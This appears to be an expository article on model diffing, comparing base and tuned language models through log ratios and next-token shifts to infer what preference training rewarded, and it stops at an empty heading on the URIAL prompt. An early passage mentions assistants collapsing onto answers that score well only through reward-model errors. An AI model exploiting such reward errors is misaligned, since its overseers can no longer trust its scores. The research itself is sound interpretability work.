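# Comparing base and tuned language models to infer what preference training rewarded

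## Base models, tuned models and the unknown feedback target

Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. They first train a language model only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests, which produces a tuned model (also called a chat, instruct or aligned model). Part of the second phase is preference training. A human rater, or a second model applying a written set of principles, marks some answers as better than others, and the training makes answers of the better kind more likely. The feedback target is whatever this marking rewarded, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Developers seldom publish enough for anyone else to work it out.

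Outsiders with access to both a base model and its tuned version can compare them to infer what preference training rewarded. Suppose the tuned model opens far more of its answers with a compliment to the questioner. Raters may have liked compliments, the developer may have put flattering examples into an earlier training stage, or the compliments may have come along with something else that raters liked. Researchers have compared such models in several ways, including by the probabilities they assign to the next word and by the numbers inside the networks. Much of this work is called model diffing, which means comparing a model before and after training to study how training changed it.

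### From text prediction to preference training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as the next token, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the corpus. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model computes the logits through many layers, and the vector it produces at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

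*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three stages usually used to turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to imitate high-quality example answers. The SFT model then produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, human labellers choose the one they prefer, and the developer trains a reward model on these comparisons to score new answers. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent; if A's reward is higher by one, it is about 73 per cent. In the last stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers with high scores.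 The paper's own method, DPO, drops the separate reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods count as preference training.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, reinforcement learning against a reward model can make the assistant collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. To discourage this, developers subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the answers that the tuned model gives. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the tuned model favours answers to which the reference model gives low probability.

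### What developers withhold, and what a comparison needs

The best regular survey of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score AI companies on 100 indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found an average of about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and new companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also lost points. Several indicators directly concern the feedback target, including those on the instructions the developer gave to the people who produced its largest sources of human data, the capabilities it optimised for after pretraining, and the characteristics it wanted in the model's responses. Training data was among the topics companies were least open about. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4,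 then its flagship model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Even a company with full marks would leave the question partly open, because a reward model learns from the raters' actual choices, and tired or hurried raters do not always follow the developer's instructions.

The base model's training is hardly better documented than the tuning. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria for documenting pretraining. The average release met 8.9 of them. Only three releases met the criterion on the subject domains of the training text, and only two met the criterion on its languages. So an outsider usually cannot tell how much assistant-like dialogue a base model was trained on, and a habit that seems to come from tuning may have originated in that dialogue.

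How much a researcher can learn by comparing two models depends on access. With outputs alone, the researcher has to estimate probabilities by counting, which is slow. Distinguishing an answer with probability 0.35 from one with probability 0.40 takes nearly 1,500 samples from each model at the usual standards of significance and power. Long free-form answers almost never repeat, so the researcher can count only their features, such as the presence of a compliment. With logits, the researcher can calculate the exact probability of any supplied text without counting. Access to the weights provides both logits and activations, and every method that examines the network's internals requires it. In each case the researcher needs the same access to both models.

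The best-known commercial assistants do not meet that condition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes closed models as available only through a programming interface, and that interface normally gives access to the tuned model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applies its method to the finished assistant because, in many practical cases, neither the pretrained model nor the SFT model is available. Comparisons therefore concentrate on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of these come without training code or training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a comparison is still possible if the developer publishes both the base and tuned weights. Some developers publish only one of the two. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss release, for example, consisted of two finished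 reasoning models without their base models.

Many current model families include a base model. Islam and Zaman's audit, which is not exhaustive and ended its search at the end of August 2026, covers base releases in the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Ministral 3, OLMo 3, Apertus and Marin families, among others. DeepSeek lists V4-Flash-Base beside V4-Flash in its public collection. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes log ratios (the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for a text to the reference model's) for released pairs from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families.

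Developers rarely publish anything between the base model and the finished assistant. Oh and colleagues studied only public pairs because most providers don't release their intermediate checkpoints, the saved states of a model partway through training. The main exception is the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo project, which publishes its data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. For most model families, outsiders have a base model and a finished assistant but don't know how many training stages separate them.

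### Four claims of rising strength

Reports on such comparisons slide easily from "the tuned model does this more" to "the company rewarded this". Between the two lie several separate claims. None of them follows from the one before it, and each takes more evidence to establish:

1. Difference: the tuned model shows some behaviour more often, or less often, than the base model in the same context.
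2. Stage: preference training caused the difference, and not SFT or some other stage.
3. Reward: the feedback scored answers with the behaviour above comparable answers without it.
4. Intent: the developer wanted the feedback to do so.

Showing that a base model and its tuned version differ is the easy part. It requires only a released pair of models, a fair choice of prompts and enough data. In the compliments example, anyone with both sets of weights could settle whether the models differ in an afternoon.

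Checkpoints from just before and just after preference training are the most direct evidence of which training stage caused a difference between a base model and a tuned one. Without them, a researcher needs an argument that rules out supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Politeness, for example, could come from SFT, because people paid to write example answers tend to be polite, and a model trained to imitate them will be polite too.

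Preference training can also cause a behaviour that no feedback rewarded. Xiao and colleagues report that preference-trained models tend to put most of their probability on a single option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not that option is right. They attribute this to a general tendency to collapse onto one answer, which the models learn from ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers and carry over to questions of a quite different form. The feedback need not have rewarded overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. Sharpening, in which tuning concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favoured, can also make a behaviour more common without any reward specific to it.

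Preference training can also reward a feature without producing a difference between the base and tuned models. If the base model already did what the raters liked almost every time, or if every answer they compared had the rewarded feature, training had little or nothing to change. Although a difference between the models can be evidence that a feature was rewarded, finding no difference is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

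Evidence of what a developer intended to reward comes from documents and testimony. The models themselves provide little evidence of intent, because a reward model can have preferences that nobody chose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The developer is unlikely to have intended both preferences.

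### The optimum of preference training

One argument promises to carry an outsider from a difference straight to a reward. It rests on the mathematics of the KL penalty. Fix a prompt, and write q(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, p(y) for the tuned model's probability of it, and r(y) for its reward. Preference training by reinforcement learning tries to choose p so as to maximise

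J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers. The first term is the average reward, the second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β is a positive number by which the developer sets the strength of the penalty.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a short derivation of the answer. The probabilities must add up to one, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

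r(y) − β [log p(y) − log q(y) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for log p(y) gives log q(y) + r(y)/β plus a term that is the same for every answer. Take exponentials, and choose the common term so that the probabilities add up to one:

p(y) = q(y) exp[r(y)/β] / Z, with Z = Σ q(y) exp[r(y)/β]

The ideal tuned model thus takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A larger β makes this factor less steep and keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. We can rearrange J(p) as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from the ideal model's distribution. Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum at this distribution and nowhere else.

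The result is much older than chat assistants. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the same exponential form appears in the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and in control theory from the 2000s, and that the literature on language models largely rediscovered it.

Its interest for outsiders comes from reading it backwards, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Take logarithms and rearrange:

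r(y) = β log [p(y) / q(y)] + β log Z

The quantity log [p(y)/q(y)] is the log ratio, and anyone with the logits of both models can compute it. Z is another matter, since it sums over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of answer B from that of answer A:

r(A) − r(B) = β { log [p(A)/q(A)] − log [p(B)/q(B)] }

Of two answers to the same prompt, the one with the larger relative gain in probability had the higher reward, and the difference between their log ratios equals the difference between their rewards divided by β. This doesn't hold across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged. The formula can therefore show whether a polite refusal outscored a curt one to the same request, but not whether refusals to that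 request scored higher than jokes in reply to another.

### A worked example

The catch is the word "reference". The formula holds between the model just before preference training and the model just after it. What outsiders usually have is the base model. Take a prompt with two answers of interest, A and B, and suppose that the probabilities develop like this:

| | Base model | After SFT | After preference training |
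|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| All other answers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Odds of A against B | 0.33 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

An outsider who has only the base and tuned models computes log ratios of log (0.40/0.10) = 1.39 for A and log (0.20/0.30) = −0.41 for B. The difference is 1.79, so the formula gives a reward gap of 1.79β in favour of A. The developer also has the SFT model, which is the right reference, and gets log (0.40/0.35) = 0.13 for A and log (0.20/0.25) = −0.22 for B. The gap is then 0.36β, so the outsider has overstated it by a factor of five.

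The bottom row shows that SFT multiplied the odds of A against B by 4.2, and preference training multiplied them by a further 1.43. SFT, which did not reward any answers, therefore accounts for four fifths of the total change on a logarithmic scale.

The outsider got the direction right only by luck. If the last column instead had A at 0.30 and B at 0.25, with everything else unchanged, the odds of A against B would still have risen from 0.33 in the base model to 1.20 in the final one, and comparing those two models would give a gap of 1.28β in favour of A. But the odds after SFT were 1.40, so preference training would have lowered them, and the true gap would be 0.15β in favour of B. Using the base model as the reference gives the wrong sign where SFT has overshot what the raters liked.

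Oh and colleagues ran a small experiment to measure how much substituting another model for the true reference matters in practice. They took a tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained it for 200 steps by reinforcement learning on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference exactly. For each of 64 new puzzles, they sampled 128 attempts and used the log ratio to pick one. In Sokoban, where every move has a certain outcome, they picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference. With the corresponding base model as the reference, their picks beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Averaging the weights of the base model and the final trained model gave a reference that made up about 60 per cent of the difference. In FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds only four times in five, all three references did about equally well, and all fell far short of a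 perfect choice.

The same paper also has evidence on the other side. On released pairs, the log ratio picked better attempts at tool-use tasks, on average, than several trained reward models did. The log ratio evidently retains some reward signal even with the wrong reference, although the method of combining token scores was chosen separately for each task, which inflates the result. The result also concerns task success, which can be checked independently, unlike the preferences of unknown raters.

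### Where the formula fails even with the right reference

Even if a developer published its SFT model, the log ratio would be an imperfect record of the reward. The first problem is β, which developers need not disclose and outsiders cannot infer. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) observes that doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimal model unchanged, so no property of the two models can separate β from the scale of the rewards. In the example, the reward gap between A and B is 0.36β. If rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, β = 1 means that raters preferred A about 59 per cent of the time, while β = 0.1 means that they preferred it 51 per cent of the time, which is close to indifference. Without knowing β, we can still rank the answers, but we cannot tell how strongly raters preferred one to another or compare the strength of preferences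 between models from different developers.

The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum, which PPO, the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, only approximates. Developers stop training when the budget runs out or the evaluations look good. Oh and colleagues assume that released models are close to optimal, but admit that this is barely falsifiable because outsiders see neither the training configuration nor the logs. Some newer algorithms have no explicit KL penalty and only clip the size of each update. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping amounts to a KL constraint, but their proof assumes that every probability stays within a narrow range around the reference model's. Standard PPO instead clips relative to the model from the previous round, so many small updates can add up to a large departure from the reference model.

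The formula also cannot show whether its assumptions have failed. Any two models with non-zero probabilities yield a set of log ratios, which can always be read as the rewards that would have turned the first model into the second. Christian and colleagues deliberately treat Llama as a tuned version of Gemma, which it is not, and compute the "reward" that would turn Gemma into Llama. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranks first and "Love" second from the bottom. These results describe well how the two models differ, but they would be false as an account of training, even though the arithmetic is the same as for a real base model and its tuned version.

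Real pipelines also tend to use more than one reward. If a developer trains first for helpfulness, with reward r₁ and penalty β₁, and then takes the result as the new reference and trains for brevity, with r₂ and β₂, the log ratio across both rounds equals r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂, up to the usual constant. A net 0.36 in favour of answer A could be 1.36 for its helpfulness less 1.00 for its length. Infinitely many other pairs give the same total, and separating the two terms would require a checkpoint from between the rounds. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between the log ratio and any reward the model received, because the smaller model picks up habits for which only its teacher was rewarded.

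Most comparisons measure single tokens, but the reward usually attaches to a finished answer. Oh and colleagues show that at the optimum, the log ratio of one token, multiplied by β, equals the token's advantage, which is how much better the answer is expected to turn out with that token than on average at that point. A token can therefore gain probability even if raters had no preference for the token itself. If raters liked complete, confident answers, and such answers often begin with "Sure", then the probability of "Sure" will rise, even though an answer might have scored just as well without it.

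Finally, researchers can learn little from samples about how the reward treated answers that neither model ever gives. Suppose C is a threat against the user, with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model. A reward that puts C 5β above the typical answer raises its probability to about one in seven million, while a reward that puts it 5β below lowers it to under one in a hundred billion. Although these rewards treat threats in opposite ways, the two resulting assistants would look the same in any sample of practical size. Exact logits do not help much, because reinforcement learning scores only the answers that the model produces in training. If C never came up, the reward never acted on it, and the ratio in the logits for C is a by-product of updates on other answers.

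Such by-products can obscure the rewarded words. Christian and colleagues found that raw log ratios over a whole vocabulary gave large values to junk tokens that neither model would ever use in reply. They therefore multiply each log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for the token. A token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of 0.000003, while answer A in the example, which rises from 0.10 to 0.40, scores 0.35. The weighted score depends on how common a token is as well as how far its probability moved, so it no longer equals a difference in rewards. Christian and colleagues tested the score on an "authoritarian" version of a small Gemma model, made by boosting ten words associated with authority, and it recovered those words better than any other measure they tried. They had boosted the words by supervised fine-tuning,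 so the change that the score correctly detected was not produced by a reward.

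## Next-token probabilities in released pairs of models

A researcher with both sets of weights can go through an answer token by token and see where the base model would have chosen differently. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) worked out a simple way to do this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, and several later studies use it almost unchanged. The method measures token distribution shift, the change in next-token probabilities between the base and tuned models in the same context.

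### How the comparison works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the tuned model a prompt and let it answer by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step.
2. Give the base model the same prompt, followed by the tuned model's answer up to some position, and compute its probabilities for the next token. Do this for every position in the answer.
3. At each position, sort the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and find the place of the tuned model's token in the list. This is the token's base rank.
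4. Class the token as unshifted if its base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3.

At each position, the base model predicts the next token from the text that the tuned model has written up to that point. The researcher discards the predicted token before moving to the next position, so none of the text comes from the base model.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the tuned model replies "Thank you for asking! The capital of Australia is Canberra." The numbers below are invented, but Llama-2-chat, one of the assistants in the study, does open answers this way.

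| Token | Base rank | Class | Base probability | Tuned probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank | 60 | shifted | 0.001 | 0.60 | 6.40 |
| you | 1 | unshifted | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| for | 1 | unshifted | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| asking | 3 | marginal | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| ! | 2 | marginal | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| The | 1 | unshifted | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| capital | 1 | unshifted | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
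| of | 1 | unshifted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Australia | 1 | unshifted | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| is | 1 | unshifted | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Canberra | 1 | unshifted | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| . | 1 | unshifted | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

Nine of the 12 tokens are unshifted, two are marginal and one is shifted. The log ratio of the whole answer is the sum of the last column, about 13.2.

### The results of 2023

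Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 test prompts. In the answers of Llama-2-7b-chat, 77.7 per cent of tokens were unshifted relative to the base model, Llama-2-7b, and 92.2 per cent were among the base model's top three. The remaining 7.8 per cent were shifted, slightly more than the 5 to 7 per cent they report for the three pairs of models they tested. The models are now old, but the figures are still commonly used for comparison.

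The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or layout of an answer. "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To" came up often in all three pairs. Other examples were "Thank", "Hello", "sorry", "Instead" and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which tends to introduce a closing reminder. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base and tuned models had the same first choice for the name "Chihuahua" and for most of the details of the breed's weight and length.

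Such a list depends partly on the choice of prompts. A fifth of the 1,000 prompts came from collections of harmful requests, which invite answers containing "sorry" and "cannot". A set of cookery questions would have produced different words. A word cloud of shifted tokens also favours common words, even if they are seldom shifted. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that "the" was among the words most often sampled at strongly changed positions in maths answers, even though the two models hardly differed at the great majority of its occurrences.

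The shift was largest at the start of an answer and shrank as the answer went on. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities fell, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token eventually rose close to 1. Soon after the fifth token, the average base rank was below 5. This is probably partly because the base model has more context later in the answer. A bare question could be followed by an answer, another question or the rest of a web page, but two sentences in the voice of an assistant leave little doubt about what kind of text the model is continuing.

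### Which stage shifted the words

Of the three tuned models, only Llama-2-chat had gone through preference training. Vicuna-7b-v1.5, also made from Llama-2, and Mistral-Instruct, made from Mistral-7B, had only SFT. Tuning shifted a similarly small share of tokens in all three models, including many of the same words. Vicuna picked up "However" and "cannot" without any preference training of its own, so the shift toward those words in Llama-2-chat doesn't show that Meta's raters liked them.

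Raters' preferences could still be the source of these words. Lin and colleagues note that developers often collect SFT examples from proprietary assistants such as GPT-4, so, as with distillation, the words may have been rewarded when another company trained its model.

Preference training may still have affected Llama-2-chat's vocabulary by making the same words even more probable. The classes cannot show this, because a token that SFT has already moved into first place stays there however much more probability it gains.

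### Is tuning superficial?

Lin and colleagues were testing the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 example answers and obtained an assistant that did surprisingly well against ChatGPT. They suggested that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning may only teach it which format to use when talking to users. Their evidence was indirect, since it showed how little data tuning needs but not what tuning changes. Lin and colleagues took the small number of shifted tokens, and their stylistic character, as direct support for the hypothesis.

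The results support the part about knowledge. If the base model already puts "Canberra" first after "The capital of Australia is", tuning did not teach the model the capital. But "superficial" also suggests that tuning changed little of importance, and a count of shifted tokens is poor evidence for that.

One difficulty is that the tuned model wrote the prefix. In the worked example, the base model agrees with nine of the 12 tokens, but only when given the tuned model's preceding text, which makes agreement easier. On its own, the base model would produce this answer about once in 2.7 million attempts, compared with about once in five for the tuned model. Lin and colleagues report that untuned models given a bare question often repeat it, make up further questions or add background instead of answering. They wrote a prompt called URIAL to supply the missing context.

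Comparing the models on text written by the tuned model also hides behavior that tuning removed. Suppose the base model often swears and the tuned model never does. The tuned model's text may contain few places where swearing was likely, so the comparison may barely show the habit that raters punished most. Finding such habits requires running both models on other text, as later methods do when they search a corpus for large differences in logits.

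Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, reversed the procedure. They had the base model write solutions to problems from a maths benchmark and recorded which token a version trained by reinforcement learning would have ranked first at each position. In four pairs of models, the trained model's first choice differed from the base model's at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions. Where the two differed, the trained model's choice was on average about second in the base model's ranking. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12 per cent of positions. For this kind of training, at least, the close agreement does not depend on the tuned model writing the text. Chat assistants are a harder case, because a base model may continue a question with something nothing like an answer.

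Classifying tokens by rank also misses changes in probability. In the table, "capital" goes from 0.50 to 0.97 and counts as unshifted. The nine unshifted tokens in the example together account for more than a fifth of the answer's log ratio. Suppose the base model gives four possible openings probabilities of 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19. If tuning raises the last to 0.22, making it the tuned model's first choice, the procedure classes it as shifted, although its log ratio is 0.15, against 0.66 for "capital".

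Meng and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with two models made from it by reinforcement learning on maths problems. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's next-token probabilities with the average of the two. It runs from 0, when the models agree completely, to 0.69, when they have no token in common. At positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, about 30 per cent of the trained model's first choices were already the base model's first choice, so base rank would class them as unshifted. This is a serious loss for an outsider who wants to learn about rewards, because nobody can recover a log ratio from a rank.

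### How much a few tokens can decide

A few changed tokens may determine what an answer says. Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to the test prompts averaged 247 words, so at 7.8 per cent the average answer contained about 19 shifted tokens or more. If one of them is "cannot" in the first sentence, the rest of the answer will be a refusal. The base model may then predict nearly every word of the rest, since few texts say "I cannot help with that" and then help.

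Meng and colleagues tested this directly by using two models to generate each answer. In the forward version, the base model generates the answer, but wherever the divergence between the models exceeds a threshold, the next token comes from the model trained by reinforcement learning. In the reverse version, the trained model generates the answer and the base model supplies the tokens at those positions. The researchers also limited the number of swaps per answer to see how the effect builds up.

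On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved about 8 per cent and a trained version called SimpleRL about 25 per cent. Swapping an average of 38 SimpleRL tokens into the base model's answers, under 4 per cent of each answer, raised the base model to SimpleRL's level. Swapping 29 base-model tokens into SimpleRL's answers lowered SimpleRL to the base model's level. A stronger version, trained with an algorithm called DAPO, solved about 45 per cent. Giving the base model that ability took 280 swaps, and removing it from the DAPO version took 173. Accuracy rose and fell gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token accounted for the difference.

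Most of the base model's substitutes were plausible in context, and a human reader would often have considered the two choices interchangeable. But choices that seem purely stylistic in a list of shifted words can lead to a different line of reasoning. This weakens the inference from "the shifted tokens are stylistic" to "the change is superficial".

Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. The mixture matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, but this would happen with any two models, because the procedure always reproduces the trained model's own greedy answer. Where the first choices agree, the base model's token is already the one the trained model would have written. Their control is more informative. Random substitutes from the base model's top 20 tokens did no better than the unaided base model,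 and often did worse, so the particular tokens matter.

### Where the base model is undecided

Shifted tokens tend to occur where the base model is uncertain. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) applied the same base-rank test to larger models and measured how certain the base model was at each position. On school maths problems, Llama-2-70b and its chat version disagreed on the top token at more than 90 per cent of positions where the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.1. Positions where that probability was below 0.5 made up only 11 per cent of the total but contained over 80 per cent of the shifted tokens.

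They used this to steer a large base model. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, then a small tuned model supplies one word, and the base model resumes. About a tenth of the tokens come from the small model. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, Llama-2-70b alone scored 33.8 per cent and the small Llama-2-7b-chat scored 42.5. Together they scored 57.9, slightly above Llama-2-70b-chat's 56.7. The small model mainly got the base model to answer in a useful form, so it did not need to know much about the tasks.

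Akgül and colleagues found the same pattern in maths. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The base model's entropy was roughly eight to 13 times as high where the two models preferred different tokens as where they agreed. The researchers then inserted the trained model's tokens wherever the base model's entropy was above a fixed value, without checking whether the models disagreed there. Unlike the exact match above, a match in accuracy was therefore not guaranteed. The insertions matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another, and closed part of the gap for the other two.

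The mathematics of preference training gives a reason to expect the pattern. At the optimum, a token's log ratio is its advantage, or expected benefit to the answer, divided by β. Suppose the base model is the reference and gives two tokens probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25. The less likely token becomes the first choice once its advantage is higher by 0.18β. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.03, its advantage must be higher by 3.5β, so a small preference that changes the first choice when the probabilities are close can leave it unchanged when they are far apart.

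Almost any reward would produce shifts mostly where the base model is undecided, so the location of the shifts reflects the base model as much as the feedback. A shift against a confident prediction is stronger evidence of what was rewarded, because it takes more training pressure, but how often such shifts occur also depends on the algorithm. Meng and colleagues found that SimpleRL's changes were concentrated where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO, which drops the KL penalty and allows larger upward steps, also overrode many confident predictions. Both models were trained on maths from the same base model, so a reader who knew nothing about the algorithms could easily mistake the contrast for a difference in what the developers rewarded.

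### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

If SFT and reinforcement learning affected next-token probabilities differently, an outsider might be able to tell them apart without intermediate checkpoints. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems with each method and applied the classes from 2023 to the results. Their reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In its basic form, a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The table shows their figures beside those for Llama-2-7b-chat.

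| Tuning | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat: SFT and preference training (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Llama-2-chat looks far more like the SFT model than the GRPO model. That fits the evidence from Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct that SFT produces most of the shift in chat assistants, but the models, prompts and tasks compared here differ. GRPO here rewarded correct answers, whereas preference training on human judgements may spread its changes more widely. The starting points also differ, since at least one of the "base" models in the reasoning study, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, was already tuned.

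Other studies also find that reinforcement learning changes next-token probabilities less than SFT does. Meng and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, on Qwen2.5-32B. Divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions in DAPO's answers and more than 98 per cent in SimpleRL's, whereas SFT changed many more positions throughout the answer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a consistently lower KL divergence from the starting model after reinforcement learning on maths than after SFT.

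A likely reason is that the example answers in SFT contain words the model would hardly ever have chosen, while reinforcement learning can promote only tokens that the model samples. Even at the strongly changed positions in DAPO's answers, only about 5 per cent of the trained model's first choices had a base probability below 0.01, and for SimpleRL almost none did. A word like "Thank" in the worked example, which jumps from 60th place to first, therefore seems more likely to come from SFT. This is a reasonable guess about a single word, but the jump alone cannot show which training stage caused the change, because long reinforcement learning can raise a token's probability a little at a time and SFT also makes many small changes.

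The amount of training may also explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained the SFT model on two passes through about 114,000 examples, and ran GRPO with a small KL penalty for 190 steps of 128 problems each. With less SFT and more reinforcement learning, the two models might look more alike.

The 2023 pattern does not always hold for reasoning models trained by imitation. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between an ordinary instruction-following model and its base declined along the answer, as in the earlier work. They also ran much smaller models on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating a stronger model. On these answers, the share of positions where a small non-reasoning model had a different most likely token fell to about 20 per cent and then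 rose to about 30 per cent. Most of the disagreement came at the beginnings of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

The model that wrote the text had 32 billion parameters and the models that read it had 1.5 billion, so some of the disagreement could come from size. Size cannot explain all of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data agreed closely with the large one from the start. A longer prefix evidently does not make every tuned habit easy for an untuned model to continue. The large reasoning model can start questioning its earlier steps at any new sentence, where the other small models would mostly have continued without questioning them.

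A list of words that shifted in training may not show what was rewarded. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* found that reinforcement learning on maths shifted "But" and "So", which are connectives like the "However" of chat assistants. The reward in this kind of training normally depends on whether the final answer is right, so "But" may have risen as a by-product, like "Sure" in complete, confident answers, because solutions that include objections to earlier steps reach the right answer more often. "However" might have risen in the same way in chat assistants, through answers that raters liked for being accurate or balanced. Testing whether raters liked the word itself requires showing them, or a reward model, answers that differ only in that word.

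## Prompted base models as a control

A base model given a bare question often fails to answer it, so comparing it directly with the tuned model mostly shows that only the tuned model is an assistant. A prompt can remove much of this difference. The researcher puts instructions and a few example conversations before the question, and the base model, which continues whatever text it receives, answers in the manner of the examples. The prompted base model can then serve as a control. Because prompting does not change the weights, any behavior the prompt produces was already available in the base model. If the tuned model still does something more often, tuning may have added it.

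Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) state in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that it is reasonable to say a model has a capacity if a prompt in ordinary language can consistently evoke it.

### Why availability leaves the reward open

In the worked example about Canberra, the tuned model gives its answer about once in five attempts and the base model gives the same answer about once in 2.7 million, so the log ratio is 13.2. If a prompt raised the base model's rate to one in 50, the log ratio between the tuned model and the prompted base model would be only 2.3, so the prompt would account for 10.9 of the original 13.2.

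Raters may still have cared a great deal about the part of the difference that the prompt accounts for. The ideal tuned model only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it. SFT may first make some new behaviour available, but preference training then mostly promotes things the model can already do. A prompt does too, so both can make the same "Thank you for asking!" more likely. Nearly everything that raters rewarded was already available to the model, so a behaviour's availability is not evidence that they didn't reward it.

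If prompting can get a behavior from the base model, that counts against the claim that tuning taught the model something new. Any difference that remains between the prompted base model and the tuned model doesn't establish that preference training rewarded the behavior, since the difference may come from SFT, be a by-product of other rewards, or disappear with a better prompt.

### The URIAL prompt

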